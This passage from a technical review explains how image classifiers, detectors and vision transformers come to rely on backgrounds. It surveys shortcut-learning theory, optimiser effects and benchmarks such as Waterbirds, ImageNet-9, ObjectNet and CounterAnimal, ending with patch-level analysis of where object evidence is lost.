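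The same pattern appeared in photographs. On the celebrity faces, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training picture misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and models that fitted every training picture had at least 42.4%. In these comparisons, the researchers weighted the training examples so that each group counted equally. Using a smaller network was not enough on its own, because models of every size did badly on the worst group without that weighting.

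The evidence is weaker for large networks trained from end to end, because the Waterbirds models in this experiment were simple classifiers on top of a fixed network and the mathematical analysis covers a linear model. Training settings also matter a great deal, and some can leave a network much less dependent on the background. Fazla and Hashemi reached a worst-group accuracy of about 81% on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, without using any information about the backgrounds. They gave the two bird classes equal weight and set the penalty on large weights to 0.1. The 60.0% result from 2019 reflects one training recipe, which used the usual penalty of 0.0001.

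### When the shortcut is simpler than the true rule

In the two-weight model, α sets how well the background predicts the label and β_s sets how easily the model can pick it up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, and generated artificial data in which they could vary one while holding the other fixed. They found that a network may rely more on the feature that is easier to extract, even when the other predicts the label better. In natural images too, standard vision networks relied on non-core features more than the statistics of the data justified. The classifier for cows and camels used the ground exactly as much as the evidence warranted, but a network with a bias towards available features will rely on them more than that.

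Their theory implies that this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. The theory doesn't predict the bias for a linear network, so the two-weight model probably makes recovery look easier than it is.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate once a network has been trained. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measured availability rose with that correlation. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than another. The Waterbirds dataset has such an extra shortcut, because most of its birds are landbirds and a network can do fairly well by favouring that answer.

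In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that training can make a network rely on a shortcut even when the true rule predicts every label correctly. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a network has to learn how they combine. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and a network can use it directly. The remaining numbers are random noise.

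The network has a layer of ReLU neurons and an output layer that averages their outputs, with some counting towards +1 and others towards −1. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training procedure, adjusts both layers at once. It uses a fresh batch of examples at every step, so memorising exceptions doesn't help. The theorem requires small starting weights, small steps, large batches and enough neurons. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer.

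Under these assumptions, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on typical examples and to 0% on exceptions. In one version of the result, this happens with roughly the amount of data from which the same kind of network learns XOR when there is no shortcut. Learning goes through three phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the neuron's vote. Neurons that vote for +1 now respond more strongly when the third number is +1.
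- **Rapid growth.** The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but the boost they get at the start is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 when d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network's answer almost always equals the third number.
- **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network is already right on typical examples by a wide margin, so they pull on the weights very little, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for it. The pull towards XOR shrinks exponentially as the shortcut gets stronger.

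Models learn the background shortcut first. Because it makes typical examples easy to classify, it also removes most of the training signal that would teach them anything else.

How much the shortcut suppresses the true rule depends on how rare the exceptions are. If λ, the fraction of examples that are exceptions, stays fixed, the exceptions eventually stop the shortcut from growing. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, this happens when the shortcut's contribution reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.05 that is 2.94, the correct weight, by probability theory, for a background that favours one label 19 to 1. The weights for XOR, the true rule, then grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ) and eventually overtake the shortcut. This rate is about 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the true rule emerges about three times more slowly at 1%.

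LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this recovery in simulations with 100 input numbers. When λ was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified exceptions correctly too. One set of neurons then used XOR and another used the shortcut, which the network never fully unlearned. This case has no full proof, although it is the one that resembles Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures are exceptions. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network trained on Waterbirds must ignore the birds.

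### When a preference for simple features helps

Simplicity bias favours the background only if the background is the simpler or stronger feature. The bias also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. SGD changes the weights most in the directions where the training examples push them hardest. Muon rescales each change so that it is equally large in every direction where the examples push at all.

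For networks without nonlinear steps such as ReLUs, theory predicts that SGD learns patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed. To study the effect on shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image. The pixel had a different position for each digit class, so the network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel to classify the image. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in another digit's position.

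The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, when the digit and the pixel indicated different classes, the SGD network more often classified by the digit and the Muon network more often by the pixel. Both were trained on the same images, so the choice of optimiser was enough to change which feature dominated.

The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first. When the pixel was faint, that feature was the digit, so the network didn't come to rely on the pixel. When the pixel was very bright, the same tendency made the network rely on it, and Muon did better because it learned the digit at the same time. Adam, for years the default optimiser, behaved more like Muon. The pattern held when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.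 Earlier studies had concluded that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam or Muon when there are spurious features, but this experiment suggests that they had tested only cases where the spurious feature was stronger.

A background can resemble either pixel. Open water behind a small brown bird is probably more like the bright pixel, and a blurred hedge behind a large white bird more like the faint one. But the experiment's images are very different from photographs, and its main comparison makes all the optimisers look better than they would in practice. It scores each network at the point in training where it did best on digits without the pixel, and a developer who didn't know about the shortcut would have no such test for choosing when to stop.

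Dragutinović and colleagues also checked whether the networks had lost one of the two features. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of each network's last hidden layer, using images in which digit and pixel disagreed. The classifier recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly, whichever optimiser they had used to train the network. Even the network that relied mostly on the pixel had learned to recognise the digit, but it gave the digit too little weight when classifying the image.

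## Tests that separate the object from its background

The bright pixel in the digit experiment was easy to study because the researchers had added it and could remove it. A photograph already contains both the object and its background. To separate them, researchers either edit photographs to change the background while keeping the object, or collect new photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar places. Editing keeps the object the same but produces unrealistic pictures. New photographs are realistic but usually differ from the old ones in more than the background.

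### Cut-out objects on new backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9, a set of edited images that *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) still lists among the widely used tests. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. A program traced the outline of the object in each photograph. For the test set, which has 450 pictures per class, they also removed by hand the cut-outs that had missed the object or kept a lot of the background.

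To make backgrounds without objects, the researchers removed a box around the object in each photograph and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. They then pasted each cut-out object onto two kinds of background. The matching background comes from another picture of the same class, so a dog might stand on the lawn from a different dog's photograph. The random background comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. The background gap is a model's accuracy with matching backgrounds minus its accuracy with random ones.

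The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine classes.

| | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Objects on matching backgrounds | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
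| Backgrounds with no object | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The two networks would score the same on an ordinary test, yet one has more than twice the background gap of the other. Across five networks of each kind, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

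The matching version is needed because pasting itself lowers accuracy. The network trained on all of ImageNet scored 19.9 points lower on the random backgrounds than on the unmodified photographs, but the change of background can't explain the whole drop, because the network also scored 13.9 points lower on the matching version, where the background still suggested the right class. Cut-outs have rough edges, some carry a fringe of their old surroundings, and the repeated strips look unnatural. Both pasted versions share these faults, so subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels their effect, provided they lower accuracy equally in both.

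Backgrounds alone also carry a good deal of information. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed classified about 40 to 50% of unmodified photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the object, because the size of the removed area can be a clue to what was there. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, although it had never seen a background.

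Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made the model predict the background's class. One background from an insect photograph made it label 52% of the other objects "insect". Both figures describe worst cases, and the 87.5% would rise if the team tried more backgrounds, because an object counts if even one background succeeds.

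They also estimated that the model needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs, meaning that it classified the original correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. This figure is easy to misread because the comparison skips the matching version, so it includes objects that the model would have misclassified after any pasting. The original background misled the model in only about 3% of the photographs.

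Training on random backgrounds reduced the dependence on background. Compared with training on unmodified pictures, it raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or 18.0 according to its table of results. However, it lowered accuracy on unmodified photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this drop seems to come from learning from cut-outs. A network trained on the matching version, which has the same rough edges but helpful backgrounds, scored only 75.0% on unmodified photographs, so pasting accounts for about 11 points of the drop and making the backgrounds random for about 2.

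### An elephant in the living room

Unlike a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, an object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and labels every box, so a change in one part of the picture can alter its results elsewhere. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a photograph of a living room. A leading detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at one. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and change another object's label from "chair" to "couch".

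The team then measured how often this happened by sliding an added object across each of 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and comparing the detector's boxes with its boxes for the original picture. With a fairly loose standard for matching boxes, the added object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. At many of these positions it partly covered another object, which removes evidence about that object and isn't context leakage. When the team kept only the positions where the added object covered none of the original detections, the figure fell to 4.5%.

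Covering one object can also affect the detection of a distant one, because detectors typically propose many overlapping boxes and then delete those that overlap a more confident one. If the elephant hides an object, the detector may drop that object's box and therefore keep a neighbouring box that it would otherwise have deleted. Keeping that box may in turn cause the detector to delete or restore others. The 4.5% figure should exclude most such chains, since the added object hid nothing that the detector had found.

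In one example, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat. They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". Background both inside and outside the box affected the label, though this is one picture, chosen by the team to illustrate the point.

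The study has no equivalent of ImageNet-9's matching backgrounds, so some of the errors may come from the hard edges of the pasted objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues did test another explanation, that the detector had never seen elephants and books together. They copied objects to new places within the same photograph, which adds no new kind of object, and errors still appeared. In one case, the detector gave the label "remote" to a cow's foot near a television.

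### Editing a photograph through its caption

An image generator can repaint a scene without leaving a cut edge, and *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one to produce test pictures automatically. One model captions a photograph. A language model then changes one thing in the caption, such as the background, a neighbouring object or an adjective, and a filter rejects changes that come too close to the label. The image generator redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping as much of the original as it can. A second filter removes pictures in which the visual change doesn't match the caption edit.

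Prabhu and colleagues applied the method to 15 ImageNet classes that models were known to recognise largely from context. The edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.9% to 74.0% and CLIP's from 56.3% to 48.3%. Two other networks lost 6.4 and 4.2 points. As a control, the team had the generator redraw the photographs without any edit, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

The control doesn't show whether the edits left the object intact. To check this, 15 people looked at a sample of 50 edited pictures and, on average, judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. In one failure, the edit replaced the typewriter in a picture labeled "space bar" with a stapler. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much. But if 5% of the pictures no longer show what their label names, even a perfect classifier would lose about 5 points of accuracy, which is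 close to the drops they measured.

Changes to the background had the largest effect on the models' confidence in the right label. Human judges also rated these edits the least successful, an average of 3.3 out of 5, because the generator sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture. This makes the ranking less certain.

The method is more convincing as a way to find dependences that nobody thought to test. One photograph labeled "dog sled" shows huskies pulling a sled. The ResNet-50 classified it correctly until the generator replaced the huskies with schnauzers. The sled is the object and the dogs are context, so the correct label had not changed. A test that varied only the background would have missed this error.

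### Object size and position

In a typical ImageNet photograph, the object sits near the middle and fills about half the frame. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied this layout. They removed the object from each photograph, filled the hole with an automatic painting program, and pasted the object onto either the same background or one from another photograph, at one of three sizes and in either the centre or the top right corner. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, which scored 76.1% on ordinary photographs.

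| Share of the picture | Own background, centre | Random background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 32.5 | 7.0 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 28.4 | 52.5 | 27.4 |
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 46.6 | 64.2 | 46.6 |

A random background lowered accuracy by about 30 points for the smallest objects in the centre and 19 for the largest. Position mattered much less than size. Some of the extra dependence on background is reasonable, because a tiny object gives less evidence. Part of the difference may also come from the pasting. The team pasted whole rectangles, which include a border of the object's original surroundings that blends into the original background much better than into a random one.

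A second ResNet-50, trained with heavier data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures), did better than the standard network on ordinary photographs, scoring 80.3%. But when the largest objects were placed in the corner of a random background, it scored 36.4%, about 10 points below the standard network.

### The right outline with the wrong label

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a test can measure whether it finds an object separately from whether it names the object correctly. A single label combines the two. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) used segmentation to test which of these abilities a misleading background damages.

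Researchers adapted Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and built a second set from unedited photographs of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors. These photographs came from COCO, a large public collection in which the correlation between animal and setting is already strong. Of the pictures with a dog and no cat, 88% were clearly outdoors and 5% clearly indoors. Of those with a cat and no dog, 71% were indoors and 5% outdoors.

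For each set, the team trained models twice, on almost exactly the same number of pictures. Animal and background were independent in one training set and matched 95% of the time in the other. The test pictures contained every combination equally often. The researchers then sorted the pixels that belonged to an animal into three groups: those the model labelled correctly, those it labelled as the other animal ("flips"), and those it labelled as background ("misses").

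On the birds, an ordinary model built around a ResNet-50 flipped 5.7% of the pixels after balanced training and 12.6% after training with the 95% correlation. Misses rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The model still found most of each bird but more often gave it the wrong name, and sometimes it labelled one part of a bird "landbird" and another "waterbird". The usual segmentation score measures how far the predicted region for each label overlaps the true one. It falls in such cases but doesn't show whether the outline or the name was wrong.

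The background effect was less clear in photographs of cats and dogs than with pasted birds, at least with these fairly small training sets. For the same kind of model, flips rose from 8.4% to 11.6% when the correlation was stronger, while misses stayed at about 11%. Achara and colleagues tried two networks with four training methods each, and in two of the eight combinations the stronger correlation came with fewer flips.

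The team also replaced the background of the test pictures with a uniform colour. Some of the extra flips remained, especially for the birds, although all of them should have disappeared if the background alone had caused them. The correlation had apparently also affected how the models processed the animal itself, so removing the background when the models are used wouldn't fully fix them.

A model's probabilities can give some warning of flips. The researchers scored each picture by how evenly the model divided its probability between the two animals, averaged over the pixels it had assigned to either. Flips were rare in pictures with low scores and rose sharply among those with the highest. A developer could send the highest-scoring pictures to a person for review without knowing the right labels. However, this check would miss animals that the model confidently mislabels. After training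 with the strong correlation, flips also appeared in pictures with more moderate scores.

### Cameras at new sites

Wildlife cameras provide a good natural experiment for measuring how much accuracy a model loses when people use it somewhere new, which tests on these edited pictures don't measure. Biologists leave each camera in one spot for months, so its background barely changes, and heat or movement triggers it, so no photographer chooses the scene. Beery and colleagues used such cameras for the main experiment in the same paper as the cow on the beach, the example that introduced this subject.

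One test used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal, taken at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten of the sites then classified new images from those sites, taken on different days, and images from nine sites not used in training. It misclassified 19.1% of the images from the familiar sites and 41.0% of those from the new ones.

The species and their overall mix were much the same, so the team considered the mix an unlikely cause. But each site had its own mix of species. A network could lower its training loss by recognising the site and favouring the animals common there, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital. At a new site, that knowledge would be useless or misleading.

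To reduce the role of the background, Beery and colleagues cropped the images to a box around the animal and retrained the network. The error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The gap between them shrank from 22 points to about 11, though the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The boxes still contained some background, and the new sites also differed in camera, lighting and angle, so the remaining gap has several possible causes.

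Using more training images from the same sites did little to close this gap. The network correctly classified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on a quarter of the available images per site, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Detection carried over to new sites better than classification. A detector scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones on a standard measure, and it did almost equally well at both when it could use the whole burst of images from each trigger. This agrees with the segmentation study, where models found the birds but mislabeled them.

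The experiment stayed within one region to separate the effect of new backgrounds from that of new species. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) points out that a model moved to another part of the world encounters both. Its accuracy can then collapse, and the overall drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Household objects in odd places

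For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph everyday objects at home. They gave each person random instructions for which object to use, where to put it, how to turn it and what angle to photograph it from. This broke the usual links between objects and their surroundings. The dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

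The ObjectNet team randomised two other things besides the background, so the drop in accuracy can't measure dependence on backgrounds alone. A chair lying on its side, for example, is harder to recognise in any room. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, also found that ObjectNet pictures are often cluttered, while ImageNet pictures usually show one object. If the labelled object is a banana on a crowded kitchen counter, a network that names something else on the counter is marked wrong, even though it may have recognised that other thing correctly.

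Borji drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside them. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the original paper had reported for full pictures. When he ran both versions with his own code, which is the fairer comparison, the improvement was 20 to 30 points. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The networks still scored well below their ImageNet results.

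Cropping recovers a large part of the loss, but it removes competing objects as well as the misleading background. It also makes the remaining object larger, because the program enlarges the crop to the network's usual input size, and the *Corner Cases* results suggest that size alone can make a big difference. Borji's experiment therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much of the loss came from the background itself, as long as his boxes were small enough to exclude most of it. The loss that remains after cropping is probably due to the odd angles and rotations, or to objects that are hard to see. Borji found many pictures in the set that people would struggle with too.

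### CounterAnimal and the cause of an error

CLIP-type models learned from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, so tests built around the patterns in ImageNet may miss the patterns these models learned. The 2024 dataset CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with common backgrounds, such as ptarmigans on snow, and those with uncommon ones, such as ptarmigans on grass. CLIP does markedly worse on the uncommon group, and *SwordBench* (2026) repeats the usual conclusion that the model bases its answers partly on the background.

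*Concept Regions Matter* disputes the inference that backgrounds cause the drop in accuracy. In its test, a standard version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easier group and 46.6% in the harder one. But the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds. The flamingos, for instance, are in different poses, and an animal in an unusual place may also be farther away or half hidden. The paper adds that CLIP's own accuracy guided the division into easy and hard groups, which makes a difference in accuracy less surprising.

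To find the cause of each error, the researchers measured which regions of the picture supported the model's answer. CLIP divides a picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. The method sorts the squares into seven groups with similar numbers, which tend to correspond to things like the bird, the water and the sky. It then blocks each group in turn and measures how well the picture still matches the predicted label. If the match score is *s* for the whole picture and *s*ₖ without group *k*, that group's importance is *s* − *s*ₖ, divided by the sum of these differences over all seven groups. Another program outlines the foreground, and the error counts as background-driven if the important regions lie mostly outside it.

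By this measure, the background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easier group and 7.26% in the harder one. (The paper isn't explicit that these are shares of the errors, but its other figures only make sense if they are.) These errors made up about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs. This increase accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point rise in the error rate. Across both groups, about 60% of the errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

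There are two reasons to think that this method counts too few context errors. First, it counts neighbouring objects as foreground, although they are context by the definition used here, so an error caused by a bucket next to an animal isn't attributed to context. Second, and more seriously, the background can determine which of two similar labels the model chooses without being the main support for the answer. Suppose a bird's shape fits two species almost equally well, and the water behind it leads the model to choose the wrong one. Most of the evidence for the wrong label still comes from the bird, so the method would record a confusion between similar birds, even though the model would have answered correctly on a different background. The method misses this error because it measures which regions support an answer, not whether the answer changes when the context does.

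The researchers changed the context in a dataset of their own, COVAR. They took 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object and had an image editor place each one in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. The same version of CLIP scored about 24 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. Its score barely fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels. The 41 people who judged the edits thought the objects were very well preserved (4.86 out of 5), but the comparison has no control like ImageNet-9's matching backgrounds, so some of the 24-point drop may come from the editing.

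COVAR also varies the object's size and viewpoint. OpenAI's original version of the same CLIP model scored 52.2% on the pictures with new backgrounds. Its accuracy fell to 25.0% when the researchers extended the scene so that the object took up less of the picture, and to 26.1% when they showed the object from a new angle instead. The drops are nearly the same, but by the region measure, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for the smaller objects and only to 16.8% for the new angles. *Concept Regions Matter* gives the example of an elephant on a railway track, which CLIP recognised at its original size but classified as a freight car when it was small. All 18 CLIP-type models in the study, including the largest, made a larger share of background-driven errors on small objects.

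### Choosing a test

To test whether backgrounds change a model's answers, a developer needs images of the same object on different backgrounds, with a control for the editing. ImageNet-9 comes closest to this. Its background gap can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose in use, though, because the backgrounds in users' photographs aren't drawn at random from the dataset's nine classes. To measure that loss, the developer needs photographs from the place where the model will be used, as with the wildlife cameras. These photographs show the total loss, but they don't separate the effect of the background from the effects of light, angle and distance. Cropping helps to narrow down the cause, but it also changes the object's size.

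Caption-based editing can find unexpected dependences like the one on huskies, but a person should confirm them by checking that the edit left the object intact. Transplanting an object can reveal effects across a whole scene, if the test excludes positions where the object covers something. A map of important regions can suggest where to look for the cause of an error, but only changing a region can confirm that it was the cause.

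Choosing photographs carefully can bring a test that uses unedited images closer to a counterfactual one. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses photographs from CounterAnimal to train classifiers to distinguish pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with one species always on snow and the other always on grass. The researchers test the classifiers on a fifth of these photographs, held back from training, and then on photographs of each species on the other background. A classifier that relies on snow and grass to identify the animals will do well on the first test and badly on the second. However, the two tests still show different birds, and a bird may also be harder to see on the unfamiliar background.

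## How background information reaches the decision inside a network

Editing a photograph's background can show that the background changes a model's answer, but not how. Its influence is easiest to trace in a vision transformer, a type of network that keeps separate information for each part of the picture almost until the end.

### From patches to a label

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, in 14 rows of 14. It turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an operation called attention lets the patches exchange information. For each patch, attention computes weights for all the patches in the picture, uses them to form a weighted average of information from those patches, and adds the result to the patch's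 own vector. Training determines which patches get high weights.

The network then reduces the 196 vectors to one summary, a step called pooling. Some vision transformers average the vectors. ViT-B/16 instead has an extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information from the patches through attention. Its final value is the summary. The last layer computes each label's score by multiplying the summary by that label's list of weights.

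The background can affect the result at every stage. Many of the patches show only background, and those at the object's edge show some of both. When patches exchange information, a patch on a cow's flank can take in information about the grass, and vice versa. Pooling can then give the background too much weight. Suppose a cow on sand covers 49 of the 196 patches, and in each of these the score for "cow" is 4 points higher than the score for "camel". In each of the 147 sand patches, "camel" is 2 points higher. The average lead of "cow" over "camel" is then (49 × 4 − 147 × 2)/196 = −0.5, so the network classifies the animal as a camel even though "cow" scores higher in every patch on the animal. A class token could avoid this by giving the sand little weight, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

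### Objects at graded distances from the scene

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how recognition changes as an object fits its background less and less, then looked for the cause inside vision transformers. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, contains 1,137 ImageNet scenes with the object removed. A program painted over the holes, and a person checked each result. The team also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes, which they could paste into any scene.

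To measure how far an object is from a scene, the researchers compared its class with the class of the object that the scene originally contained. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. For two lists u and v, the distance is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers calculated this for ten trained classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked the classes by distance from each scene's original class. For a scene that originally contained a hen, other birds are among the closest classes.

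Researchers tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on 953,862 pictures made from 260 of the scenes. Every model's accuracy fell as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 most distant ranks than for the 25 closest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

The empty scenes help explain this decline. Six representative models correctly named the missing object in 13.3% of these scenes on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. When the models were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. Shuffling the object labels across the scenes reduced that share to 2.9%. So a scene tends to favour a family of similar classes, which would make a model more likely to recognise a pasted object from that family and less likely to recognise one from far outside it.

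Pasting could have produced a similar decline if the distant objects happened to be smaller or harder to recognise. However, size, position and shape varied very little with distance, and none accounted for more than 0.4 points of the decline on its own. Adjusting for size, position and the difficulty of each scene and cut-out reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so some of the decline reflects which objects appeared at which distance. Differences in colour and brightness at the objects' edges explained almost none of the remaining 9.9 points.

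The result also depends on the measure of distance. Bersch and colleagues found a similar decline when they took distances from three networks pretrained on unlabeled images. But when they used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, accuracy fell and then rose again. Their distance therefore describes how classifiers separate classes, and nobody has tested whether it matches people's sense of what belongs in a scene.

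The decline is also an average over scenes. In 76 of the 260 scenes, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Most of the scenes with the strongest decline showed nature, while rises were more common in human settings such as rooms and streets. The researchers suggest that nature scenes create narrower expectations, but they haven't tested this. A rise shows only that distant objects are easier to recognise in a scene than close ones, not that the scene makes objects easier to recognise than a blank background would.

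### Reading the evidence patch by patch

A wrong answer could mean that the network never recognised the object, or that it did and the information was lost later. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that applies the network's last layer to vectors from earlier stages. For a single patch, this gives the label that the network would choose if it used that patch's vector as the summary. They did this for all 196 patches in 75,000 of the pictures.

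ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% of these pictures correctly. In another 14.1%, which the researchers call "found but lost", at least 20 patches gave the object's label but the summary gave a different one. In the remaining 28.7%, the answer was wrong and fewer than 20 patches gave the object's label.

The found-but-lost cases were nearly correct. The right label was among the summary's top five labels in 98.7% of them, and its median rank was second. By the last block, an average of about 54 patches gave the right label, compared with 142 in the clearest successes. The class token had been moving towards the right label along with the patches, but in the last block it moved away while the patches kept improving.

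This looks like a failure of pooling, but the order of the calculations could also explain it. In the last block, the class token collects information from the patches as they were after the previous block, so anything the patches gain in the last block cannot affect the answer. The count of 20 patches uses their final state, so in some cases the evidence may have arrived too late for the class token to use. Timing can't explain every case, because found-but-lost cases were about as common in a transformer that averages the final patches. In that model, as in the example of the cow on sand, the other patches outweighed those that identified the object.

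Most of the drop in accuracy with more distant pairings came from pictures in which few patches identified the object at all. Failed pooling explains less of the drop. Found-but-lost cases made up about a third of all errors, but their frequency changed only modestly with distance.

To see whether the lost information was recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes swaps the two highest-scoring labels. In found-but-lost cases, the patches supporting the second label often formed a tighter cluster, as patches on a single object would. The rule makes the swap if three conditions hold:

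- After the second-to-last block, the second label's patches are closer to their own centre than the first label's are to theirs, by more than one patch width on average.
- The two labels' scores differ by less than 1.
- The labels are more than 0.5 apart on the distance scale, which runs from 0 to 1. This prevents swaps between similar classes.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors, but it made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was (4,277 + 428 − 456)/75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. However, the team chose the thresholds using the same pictures, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. With the same thresholds, the gains in four other transformers were much smaller. The table gives gains in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

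| Model | Accuracy before the rule | Found but lost | Found-but-lost cases with the right label in the top five | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2 | 14.1 | 98.7 | 5.7 |
| ViT-S/16 (smaller) | 46.3 | 5.7 | 94.7 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | 58.7 | 8.2 | 96.2 | 1.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 (different training) | 52.5 | 8.3 | 96.9 | 1.9 |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 (averages patches) | 51.9 | 14.9 | 95.1 | 1.9 |

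In the smallest model, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it recovered found-but-lost cases, and the gain came from other errors it happened to correct. The rule may also work especially well on these pictures because each contains one pasted object of moderate size. Bersch and colleagues present it as a way to study errors rather than a practical method, and say the cause of the found-but-lost errors remains unknown.

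### What a patch's vector contains

The pasted objects covered about 10% of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches. In the clearest successes, however, 142 patches gave the object's label, so most of those patches must have shown background. The background patches gave that label because attention had brought them information about the object.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the same spread in ordinary photographs. For each picture, they identified the patch whose final vector was most similar to the summary. In a standard vision transformer, this patch lay inside the box around the object 42.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the corresponding position in a ResNet.

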